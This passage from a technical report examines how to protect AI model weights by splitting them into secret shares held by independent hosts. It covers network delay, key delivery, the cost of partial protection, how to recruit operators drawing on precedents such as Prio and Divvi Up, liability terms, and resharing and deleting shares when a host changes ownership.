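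The experiments used one processor core per server and no graphics chips, so they do not show that the FuseFSS times would fall tenfold. Their delay measurements are more directly useful, and here is what they would mean for a model that needs 2,250 round trips per token.

| Connection between hosts | Round trip | Waiting per token |
|---|---|---|
| Long distance | 70 ms | 2.6 minutes |
| Ordinary 10-gigabit cards, same room | 0.8 ms | 1.8 s |
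| 50 km of fibre, delay in the cable only | 0.5 ms | 1.1 s |
| Fast cards, buildings 200 m apart | About 0.004 ms | 0.01 s |

Two hosts in the same region avoid most of the wait, so moving them the last few kilometres closer together saves only about a second per token, and only if the network software is also fast. Batching further reduces the benefit of moving them closer. For batches of 128 inputs, Huang and colleagues estimated that BERT-Base would process 0.93 inputs per second on a fast local network and 0.75 on a fast long-distance one, excluding key delivery.

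Neighbouring buildings would help most with delivering keys. According to Liu and colleagues, a 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500. If a dealer on the same block ran one to each of the 19 servers in a slow service, it could deliver the 210 GB of keys for a token in under half a second, compared with three and a half minutes over a connection of 1 GB per second. A commercial service at the higher estimate would need about 60,000 cables, or six per server. These would cost $30 million, less than two weeks' rent for one host's chips. Making that many keys would still be a huge job.

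Liu and colleagues propose three arrangements. In the first, two large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon build small data centres on the same city block, each with its own staff and security. In the second, those companies rent the paired sites to customers, who split their data between the two sites. Liu and colleagues knew of no such service in 2025. The third uses colocation companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent space and power to customers with their own servers and can already run a cable between two customers in one building. This arrangement could add operators that own chips but no data centre.

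Each arrangement gives up some independence. Neighbouring buildings usually fall under the same government, which could order both hosts to hand over their shares. One power failure could also stop both. In a colocation building, the landlord can physically reach both servers. Liu and colleagues suggest cages that erase a server's memory or cut its power when someone opens them, but leave the design to future work. Until somebody builds one, the customers would have to post their own guards. Liu and colleagues reject the simpler option of using separate accounts in one cloud provider's data centre, because a malicious employee could read both servers' memory.

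### Protecting less of the model

Splitting only some of the weights would greatly reduce the computation required. If the hosts did 90 percent of the work on unshared weights and the rest on shares, at SIGMA's 73-fold slowdown, the total would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 73, or about 8 times ordinary inference. A commercial host would need about 800 chips instead of 7,300, and many more operators have 800.

A host that runs the open layers sees what goes into the hidden layers and what comes out, and could use this to work out the hidden weights. If it sees a 5 go in and a 35 come out, it knows that the weight is 7. The same method works for a whole matrix of weights. With 16,000 columns, a host needs 16,000 independent inputs to solve for every weight exactly. Each token supplies one, so a few dozen pages of text would be enough. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which make exact solutions harder,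 but the host could still train a replacement for the hidden layers on the input-output pairs it collects.

The hosts can prevent this leak by keeping all the intermediate values secret-shared as well. They can then multiply by a visible weight without a triple or any messages. For example, if they hold shares 2 and 3 of the input 5 and the visible weight is 7, host A computes 14 and keeps the last digit, 4, while host B computes 21 and keeps 1. These are shares of 5, the last digit of 35. But the nonlinear steps still need their keys, which make up most of the material. The owner therefore has to choose between an arrangement that needs much less material but leaks the hidden part and one that protects it but needs nearly as much material as hiding everything.

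Serving a smaller model works better because each host needs far fewer chips. Gupta and colleagues ran Llama2-13B in 38 seconds and Llama2-7B in 23. One H200 can hold a share of the 13B model, and about three would leave room for masks and working memory. At CoreWeave's average rate, each host would cost about $90 a day instead of $4,300, and almost any company that rents out chips could take part. The owner could train the small model to imitate its best one and keep the best one on its own machines. But a smaller model is less valuable, so the owner has less reason to pay for protection.

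Serving less traffic also cuts the bill, but not below the 150 chips that each host needs for its share and masks.

### Ranking the options

The ranking below is for a slow service in which two hosts rent 150 chips each. The options that add the most independent hosts for the least money come first. Removing the need for an outside company counts as adding one host.

| Rank | Option | Independent hosts gained | Extra cost | Main weakness |
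|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serve a smaller model | Dozens | None, each host's bill falls by about 98% | Frontier model stays off the hosts |
| 2 | Use a cloud that has the weights as dealer | One | None beyond an ordinary dealer's fee | Works only for models that cloud already runs |
| 3 | Recruit telecoms and national operators | Up to three | Tie checks | Small fleets |
| 4 | Use hosts without AI chips | Dozens | About half an hour per token | Too slow for ordinary use |
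| 5 | Group small operators | One per group | Up to 16 tie checks for two groups | Partial leaks become more likely |
| 6 | Act as dealer | One | About 90 of the owner's chips, or $2,600 a day | The owner could run the model on 9 of them |
| 7 | Hold one share and compute on it | One | 150 of the owner's chips, or $4,300 a day | The same |
| 8 | Put hosts on the same block | None | $500 per cable, plus suitable buildings | Shared government, perhaps a shared landlord |
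| 9 | Split only part of the weights | Many in principle | None, the bill falls | Hosts can probably learn the hidden part |

The order is rough because it weighs money against delay and legal work. Recruiting telecoms adds fewer candidates than accepting hosts without AI chips, but it ranks higher because a token every few minutes is at least usable for overnight work.

A commercial service of a frontier model has fewer ways to add hosts. It can't use hosts without AI chips, and the owner wouldn't take a role itself, since an owner with thousands of spare chips would use them directly. If the lower estimate of 7,300 chips is right, grouping is the main way to add a host. At 86,000 chips, the only new hosts would be operators such as HUMAIN, whose fleets are still mostly planned.

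## Signing up hosts and replacing one that loses its independence

An owner that has found independent hosts still has to persuade them to sign up, and must replace any host that later stops being independent. No company appears to have done this for frontier model weights. The closest precedents are services that split users' data, advertising records or cryptocurrency keys between organizations.

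### Recruiting for earlier services

In 2018 Mozilla tested Prio as a way to learn how people use its Firefox browser without seeing any one person's data. With Prio, each browser splits a measurement into two shares and sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds up its shares from many users, and combining the two totals gives the overall figure. Helmer, Miyaguchi and Rescorla wrote that year that Mozilla needed a third party that users could trust. In *Next steps in privacy-preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2019), Mozilla said that live use would require an independent company to run one server, and that it did not yet have a partner.

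Mozilla announced a partner more than four years later. Its *Built for Privacy* (2023) names Divvi Up, a service of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). Engineers from both organizations spent 2022 and 2023 writing a standard for the protocol and running pilots, according to Pitman's *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (2023), so the search for a partner doesn't explain the whole delay.

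A partnership formed faster during the pandemic. In 2020 ISRG joined Apple, Google, the research nonprofit MITRE and the US National Cancer Institute to measure how well phone apps warned people who had been near someone with COVID-19. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) reports that the partners put one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's, so the software had to run on both. A program at Amazon had to exchange credentials four times before it could read a file at Google, and a mistake in the setup could have left a security hole. The organizations had no common release process or even a shared calendar system, which made every full test hard to coordinate.

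ISRG then offered to run a server for others, at first leaving subscribers to find an operator for the second server themselves. With Divvi Up, ISRG runs one server and the customer runs the other. Jones and Geoghegan (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, report that Divvi Up has processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years. They say the hardest barrier for such systems was finding an independent party willing to run the second server, and that this stopped most would-be deployments. ISRG has a reason to emphasize this problem because it sells a solution, but Kaviani, Tan and colleagues (2024), who have no such service to sell, similarly call recruiting outside parties manual, lengthy and expensive in *Flock*. Those parties need good security, reliable service, fast recovery from failures and a credible reputation, and must keep everyone else out of the machines,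 including the company that hired them.

Meta, despite its size, also took months to bring in each new advertiser when it began measuring advertising results jointly with them, according to Dauterman and colleagues. Meta and Mozilla later tested a design with three outside operators. *Digital Advertising in a Paradigm Without 3rd Party Cookies*, a case study by Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, identifies them as a Singapore university, the cloud company Akamai and the Estonian company Cybernetica. They used three different clouds in Denmark, Germany and Sweden, so that neither a break-in at one cloud nor a raid by one government would expose the data. Processing a million records took 6.5 hours. Keeping idle machines available cost more than the computing itself, which cost very little.

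Cryptocurrency wallets split the private key that lets someone spend the money. Kaviani and colleagues found that many wallet companies split the key only between themselves and the customer, because setting up other parties was too hard. Some companies that hold keys for customers spread each key over several secure devices, but Dauterman and colleagues point out that one company installs and maintains all the devices. If that company locks itself out of them to prevent later tampering, it can no longer fix bugs.

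Dauterman and colleagues found that some of the services they surveyed, including Divvi Up and Meta's, split trust properly but were hard to set up. Others, such as the wallets, gave up some independence or the ability to make changes.

Even ISRG has ties to its customers. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists directors from Mozilla and Amazon Web Services, and ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta* announces funding from a possible user of the service. Under the strictest of the earlier rules, which counts any tie, ISRG and Mozilla would not be independent of each other, but directors don't normally have access to servers, so this probably matters little in practice.

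### Whether two operators need two clouds

The companies that designed the advertising systems argued about where the operators' machines should be. Much of the debate took place in a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. One participant said that relying on confidential computing in Amazon's cloud meant trusting Amazon, which has physical access to the machines. Kleber (2022) replied that the same suspicion should apply to secret sharing. He asked whether, if privacy depends on two operators not colluding, they must also run on two clouds trusted not to collude.

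The machines holding shares of model weights need different owners, because anyone who owns both machines can try to read both shares. The COVID-19 service and the Singapore test both used separate clouds. Some wallet companies and academic systems accept a single administrator or cloud, but Liu and colleagues argue that such a system might as well run the whole calculation in one place, without the cryptography.

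The group did not settle who the operators would be. Taubeneck (2022) called this a policy question and expected a handful of operator networks made up of organizations like ISRG. *What parties will participate in helper party networks?* (Taubeneck, 2022) records that Cloudflare might be interested and that another participant found it hard to believe a public cloud would turn down the business.

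### What carries over to weights

ISRG could not host a share of a frontier model because it runs ordinary servers. These are enough for Divvi Up, whose work is mostly addition that each server can do on its own shares. *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) estimates the cost of one Divvi Up server. The table compares that cost with the chip rental for one weight host, estimated above.

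| | Divvi Up server | Weight host, slow service | Weight host, commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 million reports a week | A token every few minutes | 144,000 tokens per second |
| Cost per month | About $2,000 | About $130,000 | At least $6.3 million |
| Machines | Ordinary cloud servers | About 150 AI chips | At least 7,300 AI chips |
| What the operators learn by colluding | Individual users' measurements | The whole model | The whole model |

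A nonprofit can run the first kind of server on a small budget, but donations probably cover part of Divvi Up's cost. In the first ten months of 2025, it appears to have brought in 9 percent of ISRG's income and accounted for 19 percent of its spending. No charity could cover part of a commercial weight host's costs in this way.

Weights also stay valuable for longer than browser statistics. An operator can delete its share of one person's statistics once the totals are computed, because the share is then of little use. Hosts need their shares of the weights for as long as the model is in use, so they must remain independent for months or years.

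A model's owner has an easier task than Mozilla did in one respect. Mozilla needed an operator it could not control, because the purpose was to hide users' data from Mozilla. The model owner already knows the weights, so it can rent ordinary servers from two clouds and administer both. Kaviani and colleagues apply the same reasoning to wallets. Their system, Flock, uses software on the customer's device to open accounts at several clouds and put a share of the customer's key in each. This is safe because the key belongs to the customer. Flock was on average about 5 percent slower than a conventional setup. Its cloud fees were between 0.68 and 2.27 times as high, but it avoided the months of negotiation.

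As before, one thief could steal the owner's passwords for both clouds. The owner can reduce this risk by using separate administrators, with separate credentials, for each host. The owner could also read users' requests, as it can in an ordinary service.

### What a host has to accept

A host that only rents out servers has to accept less than one that also runs the software, but both take on unusual obligations.

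Each host must keep its share of the weights in memory even when nobody is using the model, so it can't rent those chips to anyone else. The service also needs both hosts running. If each is available 99 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, the service runs about 98 percent of the time. When one host is down, the other's chips sit idle, and the contracts have to specify who pays for that idle time.

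Debugging is harder than in an ordinary service, because a damaged share looks as random as a correct one. Geoghegan had the same problem with the COVID-19 data. The owner can find most faults by running a harmless test model, whose shares both hosts may reveal in full. Some faults will appear only with the real model, and neither host can fix those alone.

Both hosts also have to install updates at about the same time. A malicious update could send both shares to a thief, so someone other than its author should check it. Dauterman and colleagues propose secure hardware that reports which program is running, together with a log that nobody can alter. Each host could then compare the program it receives with the published version, but a well-hidden flaw could still get through.

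Data transfer also costs money. If the slow service's dealer sent material at 1 GB per second around the clock, the 86,400 GB a day would cost about $1,700 at the two cents per gigabyte used earlier. Messages between the hosts would add to this. A host can't control how much data the protocol makes it send, so it will probably want the owner to pay for the transfer.

Liability may be the hardest term to agree on. A host can't use its share, or even tell whether it contains a model, but if the weights leak, the host may face a claim for a model that cost $78 million to $200 million to train, based on reported figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A host that earns $4,300 a day would need 50 to 127 years to earn that much. No sensible company would accept full liability on those terms, so the owner of a slow service has to settle for a smaller penalty. At the commercial level, each host would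 earn about $77 million a year, which makes a large penalty more realistic.

It can also be hard to prove who is at fault. With two additive shares, a leak from the hosts means somebody obtained both shares, so both hosts failed in some way. With replicated shares, any two of the three hosts could be responsible, and each can blame the others.

### What would make a scarce operator agree

Money alone may not persuade a large operator to negotiate special terms for a small contract. CoreWeave's revenue was running at about $15 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so a contract for 150 chips would add about 0.01 percent. CoreWeave might sell the chips on its normal terms, but it has little reason to change them. A cloud with 2,000 chips would earn 7.5 percent of its revenue from the same contract, so it has a better reason to be flexible.

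The owner can make the job more attractive by asking for as little as possible beyond ordinary rental. If the owner administers the servers itself, the host doesn't need to learn the protocol or assign engineers to it. The owner can also pay in advance and sign for several years, because operators can borrow against long contracts.

A share is also safer to store than a complete model. A cloud that runs the unprotected weights is a target for thieves and would be blamed for a leak, but a thief who steals only one of two shares gets nothing of value. The lower risk may attract operators with weak security, and the owner should still be careful about choosing them.

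Operators are unlikely to let a customer veto their investors or mergers. The owner should instead ask to be told about such changes, with the right to leave immediately and to supervise the deletion of the share the operator holds. These rights place little burden on an operator whose business never changes.

### Detecting a change and choosing a replacement

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, considered this problem when it reviewed another version of Meta's advertising system, in which two outside companies compute on the shares. Its *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025) warns that the two companies might merge, before or during use, and says Meta must work out how organizations would respond. Meta had proposed a list of approved operators from which each user of the system would choose two. The ICO suggested a rule against pairs with conflicts of interest. Meta was also considering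 audits, fines and temporary or permanent exclusion for companies that broke the rules. These plans were at an early stage, and the ICO noted that Meta had yet to decide who would detect misuse.

An owner of weights would have the same difficulty. It can require each host to report new owners, large investors, lenders and landlords, and it can check company filings itself. An outside auditor could also look for signs of collusion. Draft principles from PATCG, the W3C group that discusses private advertising technology, say that auditors with access to at least one of the systems should be able to investigate collusion, and that affected parties must be told about any abuse. How much warning the owner gets depends on the event.

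| Event | Likely warning | When the old share should be gone |
|---|---|---|
| A host ends its contract | The notice period | Before the owner makes the last payment |
| One host agrees to buy the other | Often months between announcement and completion | Before completion |
| One investor buys stakes in both hosts | Often none | Soon, though a small investor has no access to the machines |
| A host goes bankrupt | Weeks, or none | Before lenders or a buyer take over the machines |

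A host that takes money from one of the owner's competitors, such as Google, needs replacing only if that competitor is the other host or has a tie to it.

Copying a share to a new host takes hours, but finding the host can take months. The owner should therefore check and sign a replacement before it needs one, if there are enough independent operators to have a spare. Keeping 150 chips reserved at a third company would cost about $1.6 million a year. An agreement that only sets the price and terms would be much cheaper, but the company may have no free chips when the owner needs them.

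### Resharing and deletion

Suppose the weight is still 7, host A holds 9 and host B holds 8. C is replacing B. The simplest approach, giving C a copy of B's 8, would leave A's 9 in use, so B could rebuild the weight at any time with A or with any company that later took over A's 9.

Resharing avoids this. The owner draws a new random digit, say 4, and sends it to A, then sends 3 to C, because 4 + 3 = 7. The owner does the same for every weight, with a fresh random number each time. The hosts could also create new shares without the owner, but they would need B's help. For Mistral Large 4, each new share is 8.4 TB. Sending one takes about two hours and twenty minutes at 1 GB per second and costs about $170 at two cents per gigabyte.

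| Shares that somebody combines | Last digit of the sum | Reveals the weight |
|---|---|---|
| A's new 4 and C's 3 | 7 | Yes, as intended |
| B's old 8 and C's 3 | 1 | No |
| B's old 8 and A's new 4 | 2 | No |
| A's old 9 and C's 3 | 2 | No |
| A's old 9 and B's old 8 | 7 | Yes |

The last row shows the remaining danger. Resharing makes B's 8 useless to C, but if A and B both kept their old shares, they can still rebuild the weight years later. If either of them actually deletes its old share, the other's becomes useless.

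With replicated secret sharing across three hosts, B leaves with two of the three parts, and A and C each hold the third. If B keeps its parts, both A and C have to delete their old ones.

The dealer should also delete its old masks and draw new ones for A and C. If it kept the old masks and B kept the masked weights, the dealer and B could still recover the weights together after resharing.

The owner cannot prove that a host has deleted its share, because a dishonest host could have copied it on the first day. The owner can make honest mistakes less likely by forbidding backups, encrypting the disks with a key that only the owner holds, and watching staff switch off the servers and destroy the disks. Destroying the key makes any forgotten disk unreadable, but does not affect a copy made from the running machine's memory. Confidential computing makes such a copy harder to take, so it is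 worth using even for a single share.

Regular resharing also helps against thieves. If the hosts replace their shares every month and delete the old ones, somebody who steals A's share in January and B's in June can't combine them. Cryptographers call this proactive secret sharing. It does not stop two hosts from combining their current shares.

### When one host buys the other

Suppose A announces that it will buy B. Until the purchase is complete, they are still separate companies, each bound by its own contract with the owner. The owner stops the service, or moves it to C, and sends new shares to A and C. It then supervises the deletion of B's share, 8, before A takes control. After the purchase, the combined company has A's new share, 4, and perhaps A's old share, 9, but it can't recover the weight from them without another share, which it doesn't have.

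If the deletion happens after the purchase, the owner can't know whether it came too late. The combined company can order employees at both sites to bring the 9 and the 8 together, and adding two sets of 8.4 TB is quick. At that point, replacing B with C or moving the service to two new hosts, C and D, doesn't help, because the old pair still gives 7.

The owner would then have to treat the combined company like a cloud provider that has run the model unencrypted, and could restore the protection only with a new model.
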